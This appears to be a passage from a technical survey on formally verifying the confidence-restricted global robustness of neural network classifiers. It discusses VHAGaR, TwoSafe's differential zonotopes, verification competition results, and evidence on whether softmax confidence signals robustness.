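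The network hardly matters when the tolerance is large. Every image is within 0.5 of uniform grey in L-infinity, so a perturbation of that size can turn any image into grey. At that tolerance, the guarantee against any change of class is therefore vacuous for every class except grey's, because it covers no images in those classes. The paper reports results at this tolerance for two MNIST networks, and VHAGaR's average bounds on them were 98% and 99%.

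The averages are lower than the margin needed to rule out every class change, which is the highest of the nine bounds for the different target classes. On the 550-neuron network, a 5 by 5 occlusion cannot turn a "5" into a "4" if the margin is above 2, but it can turn a "5" into a "0" at margins up to 13.

These bounds are also hard to compare with softmax thresholds. The largest margin on this network averages 38.6, so the upper bound for slight brightening, 22% of this, is a margin of about 8.5. Softmax confidence has to exceed 0.9998 to guarantee that margin. The lower bound of 15% is a margin of about 5.8, at which confidence is at least 0.97. Violations therefore exist at roughly that confidence, so a threshold of 0.9 would be too low. On the 100-neuron network, the largest margin averages 3.3, and the bound for the same perturbation corresponds to a confidence of about 0.67.

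That 100-neuron network had adversarial training, and the paper also tests a version without it. Adversarial training lowered the bound from 36% to 22% of the largest margin for brightening by up to 0.1, and from about 55% to about 38% for brightening by up to 0.25. The highest margin in the dataset also rose, from 45% to 73%. With adversarial training, the guarantee for the larger change starts at about half the highest margin in the dataset, whereas without it the guarantee typically covers no MNIST image. This compares just two networks, and the paper gives results on both only for brightness changes.

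### What do estimates from sampled images miss?

One way to estimate δ* with less computation is to perturb many images and record the highest margin at which one changes class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen did this with 70,000 images from a dataset. VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times higher than these estimates. A few extreme cases, such as 4% versus 0.03%, raise this average, and the median ratio in the main results is about 4.

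An estimate from test data can therefore make an unsafe threshold look safe. For the black square near the centre, the 550-neuron network did not change its classification of any dataset image whose margin was above 4% of the maximum, but violations exist at margins of up to 20%. Testing more images can only raise the estimate, and it cannot prove that a threshold is high enough.

But missed violations among realistic images may not explain the whole gap. An estimate from a dataset can't exceed the highest margin in that dataset, which is 30% here, so it must fall far below the true bound of 80% for rotation by 10 degrees. The images responsible for the gap may look nothing like digits. If only digits matter, the dataset estimate could be much closer to the number you need. Inspecting the violating images that the solver returns would help show whether they resemble digits.

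VHAGaR's lower bounds were 25.6 times higher than those from 70,000 random images, but this is little evidence of how well sampling works, because the random method averages the bounds for the individual images, and an average is a poor estimate of a maximum. Sampling is better suited to claims about most inputs. Blohm and colleagues check local robustness on a random sample and derive a probabilistic guarantee. The sample size they need does not depend on the number of input dimensions.

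### Later work

The later work closest to VHAGaR mostly changes the kind of network or the property rather than improving VHAGaR. In 2025, Kresse and colleagues looked for the lowest safe confidence threshold in networks of logic gates, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the confidence is the share of all active output gates that belong to the winning class. They encode the problem as a Boolean formula, so an ordinary logic solver can decide whether a given threshold is safe. A binary search then finds the lowest safe threshold to within 0.05, which works because a classifier that is robust above one threshold is also robust above every higher one.

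Kresse and colleagues also check whether any input reaches the threshold they find. They divide each numeric feature of the Adult census data into at most 20 steps. When the tolerance was four or five steps, no input reached the threshold in any of their five trained networks of a given size, so those guarantees were vacuous. In a version of the task with five income brackets, some networks had inputs that reached the threshold.

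*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the same kind of interruptible optimisation to compute a confidence bound for a privacy guarantee. The direct encoding needs a separate problem for each of many networks, so the method merges them into one "hyper-network" that covers them all, and splits it into smaller groups where the result is too imprecise.

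Athavale and colleagues' 2026 verifier goes back to testing one softmax threshold at a time. They compare it with their own 2024 method, not with VHAGaR. Several runs can still give a range for the lowest safe threshold. On a network that recognises human activities from sensor data, they tested the symmetric property with a tolerance of 0.01. They found a violation at κ = 0.6 and proved the property at 0.9, but the runs at 0.7 and 0.8 did not finish, so the lowest safe threshold is between 0.6 and 0.9.

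SABRE, a program by Fukuda and colleagues, extends the idea of comparing matching neurons. VHAGaR links two matching neurons only when it can prove which has the higher output. SABRE can split the problem into two cases, one for each order, and bound the outputs in both. It bounds how much the logits change and does not check whether the class changes. But if no logit can change by more than d, the margin can fall by at most 2d, so δ* is at most 2d.

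## How large a network can be proved robust in this sense?

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues proved both confidence-restricted properties for a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs. The networks in their 2024 paper had at most 15 ReLUs. Their new verifier, TwoSafe, computes a region that contains every output the network can produce and a separate bound on how far apart two runs on nearby inputs can get. Their earlier method searched through on-off patterns instead.

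### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the region you can reach from a centre by moving along a fixed list of directions, called generators, each scaled by any number between −1 and 1. For example, the square [0,1]^2 is a zonotope with two generators:

x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5e_1 and x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5e_2, with e_1 and e_2 each between −1 and 1.

The paper's example network computes x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2, applies ReLU to both and adds the results. Before the ReLUs, the two values are

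1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2 and 0.5e_1 − 0.5e_2.

Together they form a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). This is exactly the set of values the network can reach, because applying a layer of weights to a zonotope introduces no error. Recording only the range of each value would give a square with twice the area.

ReLU does cause an error. The sum x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so ReLU leaves it alone. But v = x_1 − x_2 runs from −1 to 1, and ReLU bends at 0. A zonotope can't bend, so it has to cover the curve with a straight band. On this range, ReLU(v) always lies between v/2 and v/2 + 0.5, so we can write it as v/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e_3 with a new generator e_3. The output is then

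1.25 + 0.75e_1 + 0.25e_2 + 0.25e_3,

which lies between 0 and 2.5. The true range is 0 to 2. (The paper uses a band twice as wide, which gives 0 to 3.) Every ReLU whose input can change sign adds a generator like e_3.

### A third zonotope for the difference

If two inputs to this network are at most ε = 0.1 apart in L-infinity, their outputs can differ by at most 0.2. How close to 0.2 can a verifier's bound get?

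If the analysis uses only the fact that both outputs lie between 0 and 2.5, the bound on their difference is 2.5. Subtracting one zonotope from the other gives a tighter bound, because the parts that depend on the inputs mostly cancel. But each run has its own e_3, since the ReLU errors in the two runs can differ, and these two terms contribute 0.5 of the resulting bound of 0.7.

TwoSafe carries a third zonotope through the network, which contains the difference between the two runs at every neuron. If the inputs to a ReLU differ by d, the outputs differ by something between 0 and d, because ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. Here d is between −0.2 and 0.2, so we can write the difference after the ReLU as d/2 + 0.1e_4. The error term 0.1e_4 is small because the inputs are close together, and the final bound is 0.3.

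| Method | Bound at ε = 0.1 | Bound at ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the output ranges | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Subtract the two zonotopes | 0.7 | 0.502 |
| Track the difference | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| True maximum | 0.2 | 0.002 |

At ε = 0.001, tracking the difference is more than 160 times as precise as subtracting the zonotopes.

The method comes from VeryDiff, a tool that checks whether two different networks agree. VeryDiff gives both networks the same input, so the difference between the two computations starts at 0. Global robustness compares one network's outputs on two different inputs, so the verifier must represent pairs of inputs within ε of each other as a zonotope.

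### Encoding two nearby inputs

Take a single input feature that ranges over [0,1], with ε = 0.1, and call its values in the two runs x and y. We need formulas for x, y and x − y that cover all the allowed pairs and no others. The obvious choices fail:

| x | y | x − y | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 + 0.5e_1 | 0.5 + 0.5e_1 | 0.1e_2 | x and y are always equal, so a proof would miss pairs such as (0, 0.1) |
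| 0.5 + 0.5e_1 | 0.5 + 0.5e_2 | 0.5e_1 − 0.5e_2 | The difference can be as large as 1 |
| 0.5 + 0.5e_1 | 0.5 + 0.5e_2 | 0.1e_3 | The difference has no link to x, which loosens later bounds |
| 0.5 + 0.5e_1 | 0.5 + 0.5e_1 + 0.1e_2 | −0.1e_2 | y can be as low as −0.1 or as high as 1.1 |
| 0.5 + 0.4e_1 | 0.5 + 0.4e_1 + 0.1e_2 | −0.1e_2 | x stays between 0.1 and 0.9 |

Encodings that leave out allowed inputs are dangerous because the verifier could then certify a network that isn't robust. The other encodings only make proofs harder or produce false counterexamples.

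Athavale and colleagues solve this with one shared generator and a small independent one for each run:

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05a
y = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05b
x − y = 0.05a − 0.05b

For an interval of half-width r, the shared generator has size r − ε/2 and the independent ones have size ε/2. For [0,1] with ε = 0.1, the shared part is m = 0.5 + 0.45p, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. Both x and y are within 0.05 of m, so they stay inside [0,1] and within 0.1 of each other. Conversely, every allowed pair has a suitable m, namely the midpoint of x and y, moved to the nearer limit if it is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

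They call this a differential halo zonotope, because the allowed inputs form a halo around m, and they checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Keeping the link between x and x − y gives tighter bounds inside the network on expressions such as (x − y) − 0.5x. Treating the difference as independent of x gives bounds of −0.6 and 0.1, while the halo encoding gives the exact limits, −0.55 and 0.05.

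Each input feature gets its own p, a and b, so a network with 561 inputs starts with 1,683 generators.

### The final check

At the last layer, TwoSafe has a zonotope for the logits on x, another for the logits on y, and a third for their difference. It then takes each ordered pair of different classes j and k and asks whether the network could be confident in j on x and confident in k on y. Confidence above κ implies a margin above ln(κ/(1 − κ)), so this becomes a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints:

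- On x, logit j exceeds every other logit by at least ln(κ_1/(1 − κ_1)).
- On y, logit k exceeds every other logit by at least ln(κ_2/(1 − κ_2)).
- The logits on x minus the logits on y equal the value of the difference zonotope.

The unknowns are the generator values, each between −1 and 1. The property holds if none of the programs has a solution. Checking five classes requires at most 20 programs. For the asymmetric property, the second margin is ln 1 = 0, so class k only has to have the highest logit.

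For the toy lamp classifier with κ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the asymmetric check for "left" and "right" requires the "left" logit to be at least 1.10 above the "right" logit on x and no higher than the "right" logit on y. But changing each pixel by 0.1 can shift this gap by at most 0.8, so there is no solution.

A solution may not be a real violation, because zonotopes include outputs that the network can't produce. TwoSafe therefore runs the network on the two inputs in the solution. If they violate the property, it reports them and stops. Otherwise it splits the problem into smaller parts, where the straight bands fit more closely.

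Splitting cannot fix every failure, because with three or more classes an input can have the required margin without the required confidence. At κ = 0.75 and ε = 0.15, the toy classifier has the asymmetric property, but the pair (1, 0.72) and (0.85, 0.87) still satisfies the linear program. The first image has a margin of 1.12 and a confidence of only 0.727. However finely TwoSafe splits, some part will contain this pair, so TwoSafe would run until its time limit even though the property holds.

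### Why refinement can't simply cut the input box

Verifiers for local robustness often split the input region in half and check each half separately. If we cut [0,1] at 0.5 and restrict both x and y to the same half, we never check pairs such as (0.49, 0.51), so we miss any violation where x and y are on opposite sides of the cut.

TwoSafe splits a generator instead. Splitting p at 0 gives one part where x and y range over [0, 0.55] and another where they range over [0.45, 1]. The parts overlap by exactly ε, and every allowed pair lies entirely within at least one of them, because its m is on one side of 0.5 or the other. TwoSafe can also split a or b, which narrows how far x or y can be from m. At each step it splits the generator with the most estimated influence on the output, after correcting for p usually being much larger than a and b.

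### The 2026 results

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks, with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory per run.

| Network | Task | Inputs | ReLUs | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Predict bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| LHC | Classify particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | Tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 5 | 300 | 5 |
| HAR | Recognise a person's activity from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 6 |

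In the results below, a time means that the verifier proved the property.

| Network | ε | κ | Asymmetric | Symmetric | 2024 tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s | Both in about 2 s |
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | Both in about 2 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6, 0.7 | timeout | timeout | spurious counterexamples |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | 58 s | spurious counterexamples |
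| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s | spurious counterexamples |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 5.4 s | timeout |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 s | timeout (asymmetric), spurious (symmetric) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s | timeout (asymmetric), spurious (symmetric) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s | timeout |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | 1.4–2.4 s | 6–12 s | out of memory |
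| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timeout | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s | out of memory |

The symmetric counterexample for HAR at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.6 also violates the asymmetric property, which resolves the case TwoSafe left undecided when it ran out of memory.

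The asymmetric property implies the symmetric one at twice the tolerance, so the same counterexample also refutes the asymmetric property at ε = 0.005. TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for HAR at κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.001, so the largest tolerance at which HAR has the property for this κ is between 0.001 and 0.005.

### What decides whether a proof succeeds?

The number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to prove robust. TwoSafe proved the HAR results in seconds without splitting, while the smaller ACAS Xu network needed between 2,838 and 168,798 splits for the symmetric property. The ACAS Xu network is deeper, with six layers of 50 ReLUs, so the errors from the straight bands can build up over more layers. Training the HAR network with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights, also helped. Athavale and colleagues note that this makes other verification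 problems easier, but they did not test a HAR network trained without the penalty, so the size of its effect on the result is unknown.

The margins that the final check requires are a better guide. The asymmetric check demands a margin of ln(κ/(1 − κ)) in one run, and the symmetric check demands it in both. If we add up the required margins for each row, TwoSafe succeeded whenever the total was high enough and failed whenever it was lower:

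| Network | ε | Highest total that failed | Lowest total that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LHC | 0.001 | 1.69 (symmetric, κ = 0.7) | 2.20 (asymmetric, κ = 0.9) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.41 (asymmetric, κ = 0.6) | 0.81 (symmetric, κ = 0.6) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 2.77 (symmetric, κ = 0.8) | 4.39 (symmetric, κ = 0.9) |

We would expect this pattern if TwoSafe were in effect bounding how fast the margin can change, as in the Lipschitz condition. For HAR, a bound between 277 and 405 logits per unit of L-infinity distance would explain every proof and every failure at both tolerances. The counterexample shows that the true rate is at least 81.

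Athavale and colleagues take the extra symmetric proofs as support for their new definition, arguing that confidence often drops sharply when a small change flips the class. The pattern suggests a simpler explanation. At κ = 0.8, the symmetric property requires the same total margin as the asymmetric property at κ = 0.94, so it is easier to prove at the same κ even if confidence does not drop sharply near the boundary.

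For ACAS Xu, the proof covers only part of the input space, a box that is 1 wide in two of the five inputs and 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05 wide in the others. TwoSafe found no confident input in this box, so the guarantee may be vacuous. For HAR, the proof covers the whole normalised input space, [−1,1]^561.

### How much of the progress is due to the zonotopes?

Athavale and colleagues compare TwoSafe only with their own 2024 tool, which differs from it in more than how it tracks two runs. The spurious counterexamples on LHC come from the 2024 tool's approximation of softmax, whose error Athavale and colleagues put at up to 0.40 for five classes (the formula given earlier yields about 0.34). Nobody has published a comparison with Marabou using the margin condition, which would avoid this error, so the LHC results don't show how much the difference zonotope contributes. The HAR results are stronger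 evidence of its contribution, because the 2024 tool ran out of memory there before returning any answer.

They also write that verifiers for global robustness are limited to networks with at most tens of neurons, but VHAGaR computes bounds for the 550-neuron MNIST network, so 500 ReLUs is not a record for global robustness in general. TwoSafe's advance is proving robustness above ordinary softmax thresholds such as 0.9, over hundreds of inputs, in seconds.

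### The gap to local verification

Tools for local robustness handle far larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for networks with up to 138 million parameters. If the 500 ReLUs of the HAR network form a single layer, it has about 284,000. These are some of the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

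| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The largest network looks easiest partly because some of its queries change only a single pixel. The transformer and TinyImageNet queries are harder than average because the organisers of those benchmarks removed images that a simple method could verify.

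Tolerances in local verification are small too. The transformer queries allow each pixel to change by 1/255, or 0.4% of its range. TwoSafe's larger tolerance for HAR is 0.5% of each input's range, and its tolerance for LHC is 0.1%.

Local tools also have difficulty with networks much smaller than 138 million parameters when the tolerance grows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes CIFAR-10 networks trained to be certifiable. At a tolerance of 2/255, between 60% and 66% of test images were correctly classified and provably robust, compared with about 35% at 8/255. For one of the networks, α,β-CROWN had not determined robustness at 2/255 for 14% of the images after 1,000 seconds on each.

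The 2025 competition also suggests that covering a whole input space is feasible for one run when there are few inputs. One benchmark concerns a network's output over the whole square [−2,2]^2, and five of the seven tools solved all 32 queries, on networks with up to 67 million parameters. Another checks safety conditions over the entire state space of a control system with up to six dimensions, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 queries.

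Splitting the input ranges is impractical when a network has many inputs. Halving the range of each of HAR's 561 inputs would create 2^561 parts. A proof over that many inputs has to succeed with almost no splitting, which is possible only if the network's logits change slowly everywhere. Scaling to image classifiers may therefore depend at least as much on how people train the networks as on better verifiers.

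TwoSafe appears to be the most recent verifier for the confidence-restricted properties. SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, is newer but ignores confidence. Global robustness also has no standard set of test problems. Until 2026, the competition's file format could not express properties that involve several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version can, and that the competition now includes a benchmark on monotonicity in ACAS Xu, available only in that format. The new format could also express both confidence-restricted properties if they were stated in terms of the margin. Other teams could then run their own tools on the networks that TwoSafe could not settle.

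## Is high confidence a good sign that an input is robust?

Softmax confidence is at most 1/2 on a decision boundary, but its definition allows it to reach 0.99 a tiny distance away. The confidence-restricted properties hold at a useful tolerance only if confidence rises slowly enough to keep confident inputs away from the boundary. Whether real networks behave like this is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on their training.

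By the Lipschitz condition, a network has the symmetric property at κ = 0.99 and an L-infinity tolerance of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 if no difference between two logits can change by more than about 290 per unit of distance. If an input change within that tolerance can turn a "cat" with confidence above 0.99 into an equally confident "dog", some logit difference must change faster than that.

### Confident mistakes close to real images

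Networks with ordinary training are often steeper than that. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) altered test images from four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the network err while keeping the total change within a tolerance.

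| Dataset | Tolerance (L-infinity) | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.751 | 0.999 |

The networks were more confident about the altered images than about the real ones. These tolerances are large, though, since a change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps.

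Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran a similar test with smaller changes on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. They report the AUROC, here the probability that a random unaltered image gets higher confidence than a random attacked one. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't distinguish the two. The AUROC was 0.370 for changes of up to 2/255, 0.105 for 4/255 and 0.023 for 8/255. At 8/255, the attacked image therefore got higher confidence in nearly 98% of pairs. On the four networks for which they report the attack's success rate, the attack changed the predicted class of 98% of images at 4/255 and all images at 8/255.

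If the classifier is also confident on the original image, such a pair violates both the symmetric and asymmetric properties. Raising the threshold κ doesn't solve this, because it would exclude most of the real images before it excluded most of the attacked ones.

Confidence is a better guide when nobody is attacking the classifier. On the same 14 networks, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.920. In tests on other networks, Kalita and Singh also applied six mild changes to images, including slight rotation, blur and noise. Most of the images whose predicted class changed had small margins.

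They turn this into a guarantee that needs no Lipschitz constant. They measure how far the six changes move the logits on a set of unlabelled images, compute a margin threshold from these measurements, and accept a new image only if its margin is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source, the probability that they accept it and one of the six changes then flips its predicted class is at most a chosen β. None of their 84 runs exceeded this limit. With β = 0.05, they accepted 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks, but 63.5% of images for transformers on STL-10, another photograph collection. The guarantee does not cover the worst change that an attacker could find in a ball around the image.

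### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that high confidence is unavoidable for ReLU networks far from the training data. For almost any input x, the network's confidence at αx approaches 1 for some class as α grows. The theorem needs only the weak condition that no two logits respond identically to the input throughout any region.

The proof rests on the shape of ReLU networks:

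- A ReLU network divides R^m into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
- The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many, the ray of points αx eventually stays in a single region.
- From then on, each logit grows or shrinks at a constant rate as α increases. The logit with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

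The exceptions are directions in which two logits tie for the highest growth rate. In the toy lamp classifier, the image (0.5, 0.25) has a confidence of 0.576. Multiplying it by 5 gives logits of (10, 5, 1) and a confidence of 0.993. But along the diagonal (α, α), "left" and "right" stay tied, so confidence never exceeds 1/2.

Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't prevent this, because the lead still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can prevent it. Their example is radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distances to the training points and approach 0 far from all of them, so confidence there approaches 1/n, the lowest possible value.

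The theorem does not refute the confidence-restricted properties over R^m. Along the ray, the margin grows without limit while the network's Lipschitz constant stays fixed, so the distance to the decision boundary must also grow without limit. These far-away inputs are therefore robust as well as confident, and their high confidence is misleading only because the inputs are meaningless.

The theorem implies that, for any κ below 1, the share of a ball that counts as confident approaches 1 as the ball grows. Nearly all the inputs that a proof over R^m covers are therefore meaningless, and finding one confident input in R^m doesn't show that the guarantee applies to any real input.

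The theorem doesn't apply to the pixel box, where α can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains there. They multiplied images of uniform noise by the smallest factor that gave each a confidence of 99.9%. For networks with ordinary training, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. After they clipped the results to [0,1], at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1, so the images are almost white with dark specks. A verifier that covers the whole box has to prove robustness for confident images like these too.

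### Margins in adversarially trained networks

Confidence is more informative in adversarially trained networks. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation size ε, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates robust inputs from non-robust ones.

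They tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10,000 test images for each dataset. Exact distances take too much computation, so they estimated them with an attack that looks for the nearest point of another class. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the orders agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. At 0.75, the two rankings agree on about seven out of eight pairs of images.

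The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Both come from training methods that aim directly at larger distances to the boundary. The second was also among the most robust networks in the study, with 64% of test images classified correctly and still correct under attack at 8/255. A network can therefore be comparatively robust while its margin is a poor guide to which inputs are robust. (Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the distance from the main network's internal features, which raised the two correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.)

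Even a good correlation between margin and robustness is not enough to establish a global property. For the 30 consistent networks, a margin threshold that catches 95% of the non-robust images still lets the other 5% pass, and it also rejects between 12% and 33% of the robust ones. A confidence-restricted property allows no exceptions, so its threshold has to lie above the margin of every non-robust input. The correlation is good evidence about most test images, but it provides little evidence about the non-robust input with the highest margin.

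These results also don't extend to ordinary training. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that if all images lie close to the boundary, their distances from it may not be meaningful.

### Ignoring unsure counterexamples

Afzal and colleagues asked whether the counterexamples that local verifiers find are confident ones. They call a network relaxed robust at a reference image x* with threshold τ if

for all x: ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε ⇒ conf(x) < τ or class(x) = class(x*).

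Here the threshold applies to the altered image. If a network satisfied this at every x*, it would have the asymmetric property, with the roles of the two inputs exchanged. If it satisfied this only at every confident x*, it would have the symmetric property. (Both statements ignore inputs with a confidence of exactly τ.)

Like TwoSafe, their method replaces the condition on confidence with one on the margin, so its proofs are sound but a counterexample can have confidence below τ. With ten classes and τ = 0.8, a counterexample's confidence could be as low as 0.31.

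The resulting condition mixes "and" and "or", which most fast verifiers handle badly. Afzal and colleagues therefore translate it into a few extra ReLU layers at the end of the network, so the verifier only has to compare one output with a constant. For instance, several numbers are all at most 0 exactly when the sum of their ReLUs is 0. The translation lets them use α,β-CROWN on networks with up to 138 million parameters.

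Their most encouraging example is a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 ReLUs. It classifies one image as a horse with 85.6% confidence. Changing the pixels by up to 16/255 can change the answer to "deer", but with only 24.1% confidence. Similarly, an image classified as an aeroplane with 88.9% confidence can become an "automobile" with 22.1%. An ordinary verifier would report both images as non-robust, but with τ = 80%, α,β-CROWN proves that neither has a counterexample.

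These proofs concern the pictured images, not the network as a whole. They also don't rule out counterexamples with higher confidence than those pictured. For example, a wrong answer with 70% confidence would be consistent with them.

The full evaluation comprises 8,870 benchmarks. This total appears to count the same queries again for each property and threshold, because the four datasets supply 458 queries between them. Raising τ can only weaken the requirement, so the share of proofs would be expected to rise in any network. The results for individual datasets are more informative:

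- **CIFAR-10** (305 queries, eight networks trained to resist attacks). Without a confidence threshold, 72% of the queries were safe, 14% had a counterexample and 13% timed out. The share of safe queries rose with the threshold. This is the best evidence in the study that many counterexamples have low confidence.
- **MNIST** (90 queries, three networks with ordinary training). The share of safe queries rose here too, but every reference image had a confidence below 57%. A network so unsure about real digits may seldom reach 80% on altered ones, so a proof at that threshold says little.
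- **German road signs** (45 queries, three networks with ordinary training). There were 42 counterexamples, three timeouts and no proofs at any threshold up to 98%.
- **ImageNet** (18 queries, one network). Without a threshold, six queries were safe, one had a counterexample and 11 timed out. The query with the counterexample timed out at thresholds of 60% and 80%, and α,β-CROWN proved it safe at 90% and 95%. The other 11 queries timed out at every threshold.

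The road-sign networks had 100% confidence on every reference image. Changing an image by at most 5/255 switched one network's answer from "speed limit 80" to "speed limit 120", with 99.99% confidence. Afzal and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness because a person might check a low-confidence answer but not a high-confidence one.

The design of these networks may contribute. They replace intermediate values with their signs, so a tiny change in the input can make a value jump from −1 to 1. The logits are then discontinuous, so there may not be a low-confidence strip around the decision boundary.

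### Measuring robustness at each level of confidence

Blohm and colleagues' notion of probably approximately global robustness falls between a global proof, which has to cover the worst input, and the correlations, which describe typical inputs. They sample inputs at random and compute each one's confidence and its distance to the nearest input of another class. For each confidence level κ, they then take the shortest distance among the sampled inputs with a confidence of at least κ. The resulting curve gives a robustness radius for each confidence level.

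A simpler case, the single claim that inputs with a confidence of at least 0.9 are robust up to 0.02, shows why sampling works. If one input in 10,000 were a counterexample, a random sample of about 46,000 inputs would have only a 1% chance of containing none. So if such a sample contains none, counterexamples are probably rarer than one in 10,000.

The curve combines many such claims, and Blohm and colleagues choose them after seeing the sample. Each claim corresponds to a corner-shaped region in a plane with confidence on one axis and robustness on the other. Using a theorem from computational geometry, they calculate that a sample of 989,534 inputs will probably include at least one from every corner that contains at least one in 10,000 inputs. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the images, the number of classes or the network, because the corners always lie in the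 same two-dimensional plane.

If at least 1% of all inputs reach κ, 0.01% of all inputs is at most 1% of those that reach κ. The final guarantee is therefore that, with at least 99% probability, fewer than 1% of the inputs at or above each confidence level are less robust than the curve shows. For a slower method of measuring distances, this limit is relaxed to 5%, which requires only 31,635 inputs.

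The tests covered 40 networks with between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters, half of them adversarially trained. In 211 of 230 runs, the share of confident images below the curve stayed within the stated limit on a separate test set. The other 19 runs exceeded the limit by a small amount. In the worst of them, an estimated 1.7% of confident test images fell below the curve, where the limit was 1%.

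The curves always rise or stay level, because a higher threshold leaves fewer inputs to take the minimum over. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that high confidence is a sign of robustness. Blohm and colleagues report that the height and shape of the curves clearly distinguish adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the curves of ordinary networks have three to five steps, while those of adversarially trained networks have 24 to 60. This may be because nearly all images lie very close to a boundary in the ordinary networks, whatever their confidence, but the number of steps alone doesn't prove it.

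Several things remain outside the guarantee:

- **Inputs from elsewhere.** It covers random draws from one distribution. An attacker who chooses the starting image isn't drawing at random.
- **The remaining 1%.** Up to one in 100 confident inputs may be less robust than stated, and the guarantee doesn't identify them.
- **The highest confidence levels.** If fewer than 1% of inputs reach some level, the curve stops before it.
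- **Errors in measuring distance.** Many of the runs used PGD, which may miss a closer counterexample. The distance can then be too long, and the curve too high. The runs with a formal verifier don't have this problem, because it gives a lower bound on the distance.

The sample is another weak point. Blohm and colleagues did not have a million fresh images, so they added random noise to a held-out fifth of the training set. For CIFAR-10, they used 10,000 images about 99 times each. They prove how much the guarantee weakens when the sampling distribution differs from the real one. The 1% limit rises to about 12% if the probability of an event can differ by 0.1 percentage points between the two, and no guarantee remains if it can differ by a full percentage point. The proof requires only that the pairs of confidence and robustness be distributed similarly, which is easier than matching whole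 images, but nobody measured how similar they are. The evidence that the curves hold for real images therefore comes mainly from the test results.

### Training confidence to fall under attack

Researchers can try to train networks so that confidence is a better sign of robustness than it is in ordinary networks. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on versions of those images altered to make confidence as high as possible. This also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which the training hadn't included. Mean confidence on them fell from 1.000 to 0.633 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.369 on SVHN, but only to 0.854 on MNIST and 0.863 on CIFAR-100.

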